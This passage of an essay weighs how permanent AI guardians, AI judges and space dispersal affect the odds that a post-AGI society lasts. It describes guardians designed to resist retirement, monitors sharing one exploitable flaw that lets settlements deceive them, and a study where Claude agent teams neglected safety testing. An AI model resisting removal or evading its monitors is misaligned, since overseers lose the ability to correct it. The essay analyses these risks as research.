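With five judges, the shared flaw causes about 99 percent of the wrong verdicts, so adding more judges barely helps. If the institution makes one decision a year in which a mistake would be fatal, independent mistakes alone give it a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal verdict in 500 years. The shared flaw raises that chance to 40 percent.

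Reloading the original AI makes this problem worse. Identical copies are good at detecting drift because they all hold the original values, but for the same reason they will all repeat any mistake in those values. Judges of different designs would share fewer mistakes but would be more likely to disagree about what the founders wanted.

There is some recent evidence on how copies of one AI behave as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had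 to choose how much safety to give up.

Teams of AI agents generally did worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse, while the gap for the other four models was 12 to 17 points. A good result from a single agent, or on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another task.

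Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, team members tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84 percent of the gap, though the connection was weaker in the news task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority over the safety of the whole program.

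These results provide little evidence about how often AI judges would share a flaw, because the agents were dividing up a job rather than voting independently on the same question, and all of them were Claude models. But the study is evidence against assuming that an institution becomes safer with each well-behaved overseer it adds. An institution that adopts the remedy of making one agent responsible for everyone's safety also depends heavily on that agent.

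Copies of one model can also correct each other. During the research described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), two copies of Claude Mythos Preview investigated the same idea. One rejected it too early, but the other made it work and eventually convinced the first. Their mistakes were not identical, so a vote among copies can catch some mistakes. How many it catches depends on how often the copies all make the same one, and nobody has measured that for the kind of decision a permanent guardian would make.

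### Random errors and deliberate attacks

Error correction works because random faults affect different copies independently, but an attacker can choose which copies to alter. If a bit is stored in seven copies, four are extremely unlikely to flip at random in the same interval. But an intruder who has found a way into one vault may be able to get into the other six the same way.

Each vault also needs a way to tell whether a replacement file is genuine. The usual method is a digital signature, a mathematical code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. Anyone who could forge a signature could send the vaults an altered version of the founders' AI, and error correction would then preserve the altered version.

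HAWK shows that a digital signature scheme can be less secure than it looks. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack in about 60 hours that halved the effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to break a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

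On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The newer US standards for resisting quantum computers use different mathematics and are not affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

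If a permanent institution had relied on that mathematics, all its vaults would have had the same weakness from the first day. Years without a forgery would have shown only that nobody had yet broken the seal and used the break to forge anything, not that the seal was sound. The hazard would also have jumped when someone found the weakness, although nothing in the institution had changed.

But defenders found these weaknesses and had time to respond. An institution could require several seals based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break them all, and guards could compare copies directly. Suppose a serious break still occurs once a century, and in 1 percent of cases an attacker exploits it before the institution can respond. That adds 1 in 10,000 a year to the hazard rate, nearly half the maximum that would give a world a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years.

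To respond to such discoveries, the institution must keep learning, which brings back the risk of drift. It could instead stop all new research, but then it would have to prevent everyone else from doing mathematics in secret. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need. They note that a hack might cause worldwide trouble in a centralised world but could not in a decentralised one. Dominance reduces the number of capable attackers, but a single successful attack could then give the attacker control of everything.

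### The guardian's own failures

An estimate of cumulative risk should count both the catastrophes an AI guardian would prevent and any it could cause by malfunctioning, becoming a tyrant or falling under an attacker's control.

Suppose war, engineered disease, rogue AI and other outside dangers carry a total risk of catastrophe of 0.5 percent a year. Without a guardian, the world has an 8 percent chance of lasting 500 years. A guardian that prevents 95 percent of these catastrophes cuts the outside risk to 0.025 percent a year. If the guardian itself has a 0.05 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the total risk is 0.075 percent a year, and the chance of lasting 500 years rises to 69 percent.

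| Guardian | Outside risk that remains | Guardian's own failures | Total yearly risk | Chance of lasting 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 8% |
| Prevents 95% of outside catastrophes | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.075% | 69% |
| Prevents all of them | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 78% |
| Prevents 95% and never fails itself | 0.025% | 0 | 0.025% | 88% |
| Prevents 98% and rarely fails itself | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 90% |

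In this example, the guardian is well worth having, but it causes two-thirds of the remaining risk. Making it more reliable would now help more than making it better at stopping outside threats. Authors who imagine a wise AI guardian usually describe the threats it stops, but readers also need to know how often such guardians go wrong.

The guardian's net benefit can change over time. With these figures, it reduces the total risk only while the outside risk is above about 0.053 percent a year. If the outside risk started at 0.5 percent and halved every century, the guardian would add more risk than it removed by the fifth century. People should then retire it, but its designers would have built it to resist removal.

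An AI guardian's failures may also be unusually hard to recover from. A society can rebuild after a war if the survivors are free to do so, whereas a corrupted guardian would still have the power to defeat any opposition. The guardian could also keep working perfectly while the people it protects die out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an AI civilization to survive pandemics and volcanic winters partly because machines do not catch diseases or need crops. An institution that aimed only to continue would succeed even if such a disaster killed everyone, which would be an ending event for a human utopia.

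### Permanence and moral mistakes

The most common objection to permanent institutions is that their founders may be wrong about what is good. An institution founded in 1700 to preserve the values of its time would probably have protected slavery and kept women out of politics for as long as it lasted.

MacAskill worries that AGI could remove one of the ways moral views improve. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, very long lives could slow moral progress. The ability to choose the next generation's values could do the same, since parents and governments might give their successors the prevailing opinions even if nobody forced them to.

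The methods for preventing drift make this objection harder to answer. One method shows a less-informed copy of an AI a summary of what a more-informed copy has concluded, and treats strong disagreement as a sign of corruption. But moral progress can cause the same disagreement. Many judges in 1700 would have been horrified by a fair summary of modern views on religion and marriage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can block changes that come from reflection as well as changes that nobody wants, and that a very cautious institution might halt progress in philosophy.

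One proposal is an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could prevent coups and still obey an election. This is good in principle, but an attacker could also use any approved route, for example by winning a vote through deception and using it to abolish voting.

Suppose that allowing amendments doubles the guardian's own failure rate to 0.1 percent a year, lowering its chance of lasting 500 years from 69 to 54 percent. Suppose also that amendments would reliably correct a serious moral mistake made at the founding, while the permanent version would keep it. The amendable version then has the better chance of a good outcome if the probability of such a mistake is above about 22 percent, or about 36 percent if amendments would correct it only half the time. Judging by the constitutions of past centuries,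 the probability could easily be higher than either figure.

A society that refuses to build any permanent institution may still lose the freedom to choose its future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of falling into some stable condition, it will eventually end up in one. Without a strong rule against permanent seizures of power, that condition might be a dictatorship. Preserving the freedom to choose may therefore require a few irreversible commitments.

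A guardian able to stop every dangerous project could also decide which projects count as dangerous. The survey of positive visions describes this paradox in plans to make humanity safe first and reflect afterwards.

One reply is to make the first commitments as narrow as possible. A guardian could ban weapons that might end civilization and prevent anyone from taking permanent control, while leaving religion, economics and most of politics alone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that people could increase stability gradually, over hundreds of years, as they became more confident in their values. MacAskill warns that this gradual approach might begin with a few minimal moral rules that almost everyone accepts and lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

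AI-enforced treaties could also be designed to expire. MacAskill notes that they could be useful without lasting indefinitely. If a treaty expired every 50 years unless renewed, and each renewal carried a 1 percent chance of a disastrous breakdown, ten renewals over 500 years would add a risk of nearly 10 percent. That is a substantial risk, but ten opportunities to correct a mistake may justify it.

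The conflict would be less serious if careful reflection led everyone to similar values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is possible, for example if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would accept. The founders' opinions would then matter less, provided their institution allowed such reflection. But a ban on philosophy would be even worse in that case, because it would preserve a mistake that reflection would have corrected.

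### Diaspar

Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars* depicts an institution much like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*. The enclosed desert city of Diaspar has lasted about a billion years. A central computer keeps the inhabitants' minds in Memory Banks and gives them new bodies from time to time, so each person lives again and again. "Eternity circuits" maintain the city itself from stored patterns, according to a review in Grand Central Arena's *On My Shelves*. Clarke calls the machines "the real administrators" of the city, as quoted in *Diaspar*, a Vanderbilt University course page.

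Clarke's Diaspar has few of the defences against outside threats that a long-lived institution would need. Everything is in one place, so a single disaster could destroy the stored minds along with the city. Large asteroids would hit Earth many times in a billion years, and readers have to accept that Diaspar's machines can deflect them all or protect the city from the impacts.

Diaspar's defences against change from within are much more thorough. The founders altered human nature, "robbing it of ambition and the fiercer passions", and left people terrified of the world outside. The city therefore needs no secret police. MacAskill similarly expects that a dictatorship after AGI would have no reason to watch citizens it had designed never to rebel. Diaspar's people also believe that alien Invaders once drove humanity back to Earth and spared it on condition that nobody returned to space, but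 the Invaders turn out to be a myth (Gaydosik, 2019, *The City and the Stars by Arthur C. Clarke*).

The founders left one way for the city to change. Occasionally the computer creates a "Unique", a person with no previous lives. According to a reader's review of *The City and the Stars* on Worlds Without End, the founders included Uniques so that Diaspar could one day rediscover its origins. Alvin, the hero, is a Unique who does not share the fear of the outside. He escapes, learns the truth and reunites Diaspar with Lys, the only other surviving community, and the two communities begin to restore the Earth.

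Clarke presents the end of Diaspar's isolation as a clear improvement, so the safeguard eventually worked. But Gaydosik counts only 15 Uniques in a billion years, or one every 67 million years on average. The 14 who came before Alvin moved to Lys for good and changed nothing in Diaspar. A mistake by the founders could therefore go uncorrected for hundreds of millions of years. To let people correct such mistakes within a lifetime, a world would need a much more open process and would have to accept a greater risk of misuse.

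## Spreading across space as protection and as danger

Everything in Diaspar is in one place, whereas Parfit and Sagan hoped that humanity would become safer by spreading out. Mathematically, a group of settlements can have an excellent chance of lasting forever even if each of them is certain to die. But spreading out protects only against disasters that stay local, and every new settlement is another place where somebody could start a disaster that spreads to the others.

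### How dispersal protects

In the simplest model, each settlement has a small chance *d* of dying in any year and a chance *b* of founding another. If *b* is larger than *d*, the chance that *N* settlements and all their descendants eventually die out is

(d/b)^N

To see why, let *q* be the chance that one settlement and all its descendants die out. The settlement either dies before founding another, with probability d/(b + d), or founds another first, with probability b/(b + d). If it founds another, there are two lines, and both die out with probability q². So q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d), which gives q = d/b when d < b. If settlements die at least as fast as they found new ones, extinction is certain.

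| Settlements founded for each one that dies | Chance of dying out, starting with 1 | Starting with 3 | Starting with 10 | Starting with 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 91% | 75% | 39% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 2% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |

The civilization's chance of survival depends on the ratio between the two rates, so it can be high even if each settlement is quite dangerous. With *d* at 1 percent a year and *b* at 2 percent, any one settlement has only a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 500 years, but a civilization that starts with ten of them has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting forever. About three-quarters of the remaining risk falls in the first 300 years, before the settlements are numerous.

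Some animal species survive by spreading across space. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* describes a population divided into groups, each of which is certain to die out. Stray pioneers resettle the empty areas faster than groups disappear, so the population as a whole is effectively immortal.

Toby Ord has pointed out that the number of settlements can grow very slowly and still keep the summed hazard of extinction finite. This matters because settlements cannot multiply exponentially forever. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10 percent chance of dying in any century, and the survivors rebuild the lost ones before the next century begins. The chance that all *N* die in the same century is then 1 in 10^N. If the civilization adds two settlements each time its age grows tenfold, the hazard per century falls a hundredfold while the number of centuries at that level of hazard grows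 only tenfold, so the sum is finite. If it adds only one settlement each time, the hazard per century falls just tenfold, and the sum grows without limit.

### Dangers that settlements share

All of this assumes that the settlements fail independently. A shared hazard is one that would destroy every settlement at once. If such a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance that any settlement survives 10,000 years is at most 37 percent, whether there are ten settlements or ten million.

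A world with a total hazard of 0.5 percent a year has an 8 percent chance of lasting 500 years. If a fifth of that hazard is shared by all settlements and dispersal removes the rest, the chance rises to 61 percent. If half is shared, it rises only to 29 percent.

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) calls settlements that can survive one another's disasters "catastrophe independent pockets". Whether two places are independent depends on the disaster. A physics experiment that turned Earth into a black hole might also destroy a colony on the Moon, but probably not one near another star. Ord thinks planets would partly share the risks of war, disease and tyranny, and that misaligned AGI would probably reach all of them.

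Spreading across space gives a post-AGI world only limited protection. It protects most reliably against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which contribute very little to the total risk. It could help much more against nuclear war or an engineered disease, if the fighting or the infection stayed on one planet.

New settlements may also depend on Earth for years. A reader of Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* notes that a colony might need manufactured goods from Earth, in which case Earth's collapse would be a disaster for the colony too. The reader adds that people on another planet could not survive without advanced technology. Survivors of a collapse on Earth might live by farming, but on Mars the air would run out. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people.

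### Dangers that one settlement could release on all

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025), Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, argues that settling the galaxy could make humanity less safe. He first sets aside the dangers that a civilization can survive by spreading out. Settling more than one planet protects it from supervolcanoes and nuclear war, and settling other star systems protects it from a supernova. He then lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size, and guesses how likely each one is to be real and able to end a galaxy-wide civilization.

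| Danger | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replicating machines that hunt down inhabited worlds | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay (a more stable kind of empty space that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter) | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter (a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact) | 20% | 80% |

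The other five, which include time travel and changes to the laws of physics, each get a 10 percent chance of being real. If the guesses were independent, they would imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one of the ten is both real and able to destroy everything. But the guesses are very rough. Stone says in a note that a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be closer to 1 percent, and his estimates for the three largest threats depend on his belief that attack will beat defence.

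Only one settlement has to release such a danger. It might do so by accident, but Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end enormous suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

Ord explained the consequence in a comment on Stone's essay. If people settled 100 billion star systems, and each could trigger a disaster that nobody can stop, the galaxy would face as much of that risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. Even if each system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of triggering such a disaster, the chance of one happening somewhere would be about 10 percent a year. A 90 percent chance of avoiding one for 500 years would require the chance per system to be no higher than about 1 in 470 trillion a year.

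A risk that seems negligible on one planet can be intolerable across a galaxy. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who favours settlement, cites the "asteroid test" in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019). Under this rule, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk, traditionally put at about 1 in 100 million a year. If each of 100 billion star systems ran a galaxy-destroying risk of that size, they would start about a thousand such disasters a year.

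The danger may be less immediate than these figures suggest, partly because nothing travels faster than light. A disaster that begins somewhere in the galaxy may take tens of thousands of years to reach everyone. Suppose settled stars are as densely packed as stars near the Sun, about one per 250 cubic light years, and each system has a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster. A typical world would then have a better than 99.9 percent chance that no disaster reaches it in the first 500 years after the galaxy fills up, but one would probably arrive within about 6,000 years.

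The other reason is that the multiplication applies only to dangers that exist. If the laws of physics rule out vacuum decay, 100 billion systems are as safe from it as one. Ord makes the related point that although the real probability of disaster has to be tiny, people don't have to be equally certain that it is.

### The best number of settlements

Adding settlements reduces the risk of losing everything to local disasters but increases the risk of losing everything to a galaxy-wide one, so some number between one and 100 billion should be safest. Ord illustrates this with invented figures. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the rest. With N planets, the risk of losing everything in a century is then roughly 0.1^N + N/1,000,000.

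| Planets | Chance of losing everything in a century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 99.93% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | effectively 0 |

Six planets are safest in this example. The first few backups help a lot because each one cuts the local risk tenfold. But so little local risk is left after six that a seventh planet would remove less of it than the one-in-a-million galaxy-wide risk it adds. Even if the galaxy-wide danger were a million times smaller, the safest number would rise only to 12.

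A society could still choose to settle more planets than the safest number. With Ord's original figures, a civilization on about 21,000 planets would still have a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years. A utopia could therefore settle far more worlds if it planned for a few centuries than if it hoped to last millions of years.

Ord thinks that risk depends more on the number of independent governments than on the number of people. A well-governed system might double its population with little added risk, because its government could stop a reckless citizen. But if the number of governments doubles, it becomes more likely that one of them will choose to neglect safety.

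### Whether defence would win

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, doubts that settling the galaxy would doom it. In his reply to Stone, he argues that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target from very far away, for example with a narrow laser beam. Defenders could spoil the attacker's aim by moving unpredictably. He also expects an advanced civilization to notice self-replicating weapons and destroy them before they became too numerous. He says he is not very confident, but puts the chance that attackers have the advantage in space below 50 percent.

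Ćirković is more certain in his reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, who had predicted perpetual war between the species that descend from space settlers. Ćirković calculates that flinging apart the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their mass were converted entirely into energy. He adds that defenders would know their own system far better than attackers and have far shorter supply lines, and that plunder would be pointless with billions of undefended stars available.

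His calculation is a good answer to fears of a weapon that blows up the galaxy, but an attacker could kill the people living around the stars without moving the stars. It could use self-replicating machines that gather energy and materials along the way. Stone says he cannot imagine a defence against a machine that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them, though he admits most people he has talked to disagree. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has fought an interstellar war.

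Defence would not help against vacuum decay, which would arrive without warning. Stone and Finnveden disagree about whether anyone could cause it. Stone based his 50 percent estimate on a survey, but Finnveden points out that the respondents gave a much lower probability to causing vacuum decay deliberately than to its being possible in principle. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample is convincing. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

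Prevention may therefore matter more than defence. Finnveden endorses another commenter's suggestion that AI monitors could travel with settlers and stop them from endangering the galaxy. He also thinks interstellar travel is slow and difficult enough that very capable AI will probably be developed first. Stone worries that a hasty mission might leave before anyone has designed such monitors, and that its descendants might keep spreading. But he accepts that later, faster ships could probably catch up with it.

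The monitors would have to work without supervision. Gottlieb cites a historical analysis of empires suggesting that a government must be able to get a message to its furthest territory within about three months. Mars is well within that limit, but a message to the nearest star would take at least 4.2 years, so a single government could not run both our solar system and that star's in the usual way.

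According to Stone, any such system would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, watch for all of them and be able to stop anyone who tried to cause one. He remarks that this more or less describes God. A less perfect system might be enough if disasters were already rare. If each star system had a one in a trillion chance per year of causing a disaster, monitors that stopped all but one in 470 attempts would give the galaxy a 90 percent chance of going 500 years without one.

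But those monitors would probably share a design. A flaw that let one settlement deceive its monitor could exist in all 100 billion monitors, and news of how to exploit it could spread at the speed of light. Monitoring would make each settlement safer but make the settlements' failures less independent.

### Outrunning a disaster

Jelle Donders suggested in a comment that probes flying in opposite directions at close to the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no single disaster could reach them all. Another commenter, Dan Keys, corrected the physics. Under special relativity, two probes that each leave home at 70 percent of light speed move apart at about 94 percent, as measured from either probe, so a signal or disaster from one can still reach the other.

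Donders accepted the correction but kept part of the argument. Settlers at the edge of the expansion could stay ahead of a light-speed disaster for a long time, even as it killed everyone behind them. A ship that travels at 99 percent of light speed and leaves 1,000 years before the disaster begins will stay ahead for 99,000 years after it begins. At half the speed of light, the ship will stay ahead for only 1,000 years. Any ship that stops to build a settlement or refuel loses some of its lead.

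The expansion of the universe would eventually carry distant groups permanently out of one another's reach, but the commenters estimate that this would take about 20 billion years for probes moving this fast. A slower disaster would be easier to escape. The new vacuum in Egan's *Schild's Ladder* expands at half the speed of light, so a faster ship can outrun it.

Even a successful escape would not help the people left behind. Their world would have gone through an ending event, although humanity would have survived.

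### Limiting power, divergence or numbers

In a 2026 follow-up, Stone looks for ways to settle the galaxy without these dangers. He argues that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes almost inevitable only if there are many actors in space, each powerful enough to cause one and free to develop different values. Removing any of these conditions would greatly reduce the risk.

Settlers could agree to limit how much energy and matter any civilization may own, and have a stronger enforcer uphold the limit. This might prevent disasters that require enormous energy, possibly including vacuum decay. It would do little against a self-replicating machine that anyone can build with few resources. Several civilizations could also pool their resources to get around the limit, and the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself.

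One way to limit divergence would be to send the same AI system to govern every star, with regular updates from a central authority. If every system ran the same program and faced the same conditions, either all of them would trigger a disaster or none would. The galaxy would then face one risk of disaster instead of 100 billion separate ones. That is a great improvement if the program is good, but any fault in it would exist everywhere, and the central authority would be a single point of failure.

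Stone also hopes that civilizations might come to agree without being forced to. If careful reflection leads most of them to similar moral views, few will want to risk everyone else's lives, and they would need to agree only on that point. But agreement about values doesn't prevent accidents, and with 100 billion civilizations even a very rare exception would matter.

Limiting numbers is the simplest option. People could stay in a few systems and send robots to collect energy from the rest, or they could live in virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. Ord had made similar suggestions and also proposed settlements that choose to live with simple technology. Stone thinks staying permanently in a few systems would be too great a sacrifice, because it would leave most of the universe's resources unused. The same limit would be a very small sacrifice for an author who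 wants a good society to last a thousand years.

None of these limits would bind aliens, if there are any. Stone does not choose between the options. He thinks work on AI alignment is the most useful response for now, partly because a superintelligence would probably replace any plan people make today.

### Rendall's case against Thorstad

Thorstad thinks that settling space would come too late to end the time of perils. Rendall accepts that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but replies that only a few have to survive for humanity to have a very long future.

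Distance would make war between planets difficult and often pointless. Rendall observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Hostile AI or a dangerous ideology could still travel as information, but somebody would have to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and they might refuse all contact and use their own superintelligence to enforce the ban.

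One reader objected that a hostile AI could send killer probes without needing anyone to receive a message, and that even today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down a hermit colony. The reader replied that an AI might want the colony's matter for computers, which is a serious problem for settlements within the solar system. Rendall also asked whether anyone could build a laser that kills across interstellar distances. Another commenter cited an estimate that lasers are effective against targets that can dodge only if they are within about one light second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

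Rendall's argument shows that dispersal could give humanity a long future. If each of 1,000 settlements independently had a 1 percent chance of cutting itself off and surviving, at least one would almost certainly do so. But the argument does little to weaken Thorstad's point about timing. At the pessimists' risk of 20 percent per century, humanity would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving the three centuries it might take to build truly independent settlements.

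The argument is also much weaker for the survival of a utopia than for the survival of the species. In the example, the average settlement still has a 99 percent chance of failing. Rendall counts a colony that returns to Neolithic conditions as a possible survivor, and its people could carry on the human race after losing everything that made their society good. He acknowledges that the outcome could be bad overall if a few settlements flourished and most became dystopias.

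### The Culture and its war

Banks's Culture is perhaps the best-known picture of a dispersed utopia. Its people live fairly evenly spread through the galaxy, in ships and habitats that are nearly or entirely self-sufficient. Banks thinks life in space favours independence because a state can besiege a rebellious town on a planet much more easily than it can control a habitat that can move away.

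In his novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987), this society fights a war against the Idirans, a religious empire. According to figures from the novel's appendix on The Culture Wiki, the war lasted 48 years and killed 851.4 billion sentient beings, give or take 0.3 percent. It destroyed more than 91 million starships, 14,334 Orbitals (ring-shaped habitats that can hold billions of people), and 53 planets and major moons. Six stars lost much of their mass or changed their course of development. SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas* study guide gives the same death toll.

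These losses are small compared with the Culture's population of thirty trillion. The dead include Idirans, their allies, machines and bystanders, but even if all had been Culture citizens, they would have made up less than 3 percent of that population. The Second World War killed a similar share of humanity. According to the appendix, as quoted in the study guide, the fighting seldom involved more than 0.01 percent of the galaxy's stars.

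The number of deaths is also surprisingly low for so many destroyed habitats. Even if all the deaths occurred on Orbitals, the average would be about 59 million each, so most of the Orbitals must have been nearly empty when they were destroyed. Mobility and spare room saved far more people than armour could have. According to the Culture Wiki, the Culture kept its losses down partly by retreating early in the war and often moving whole habitats out of the enemy's path while it built up its fleet.

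The war was a setback for the Culture, but it wiped out some smaller species, including the Changers, the people of the novel's hero. *Look to Windward* (2000) is set 800 years after the war destroyed two suns and the billions of people who depended on them. Light from the first sun's destruction is just reaching a Culture Orbital, according to LibraryThing's description, and the people who watch it there live in comfort.

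The Culture's survival shows how dispersal protected it from a war that stayed local. Dispersal would not protect it from a fault common to all its AI Minds. Because Banks's ships travel faster than light, a threat could also cross the galaxy far more quickly than in the real universe.

Banks considers one of the dangers on Stone's list, self-replicating machines. He says they occasionally run wild in the Culture's galaxy, usually by accident, but do not last long against more intelligent beings, who would rather adjust the machines' software and make friends with them. He therefore assumes, like Finnveden, that defence wins.

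His setting gives the Culture some reason to believe this. The galaxy in the novels is very old and contains dozens of major spacefaring civilizations, hundreds of minor ones and the remains of many earlier empires. If one careless civilization could easily destroy all the others, one would probably have done so long before the Culture began. This evidence is imperfect, since nobody would be alive to notice if it had happened. But people spreading through an empty galaxy would lack even this evidence, and would have to find out for themselves whether such disasters are possible.
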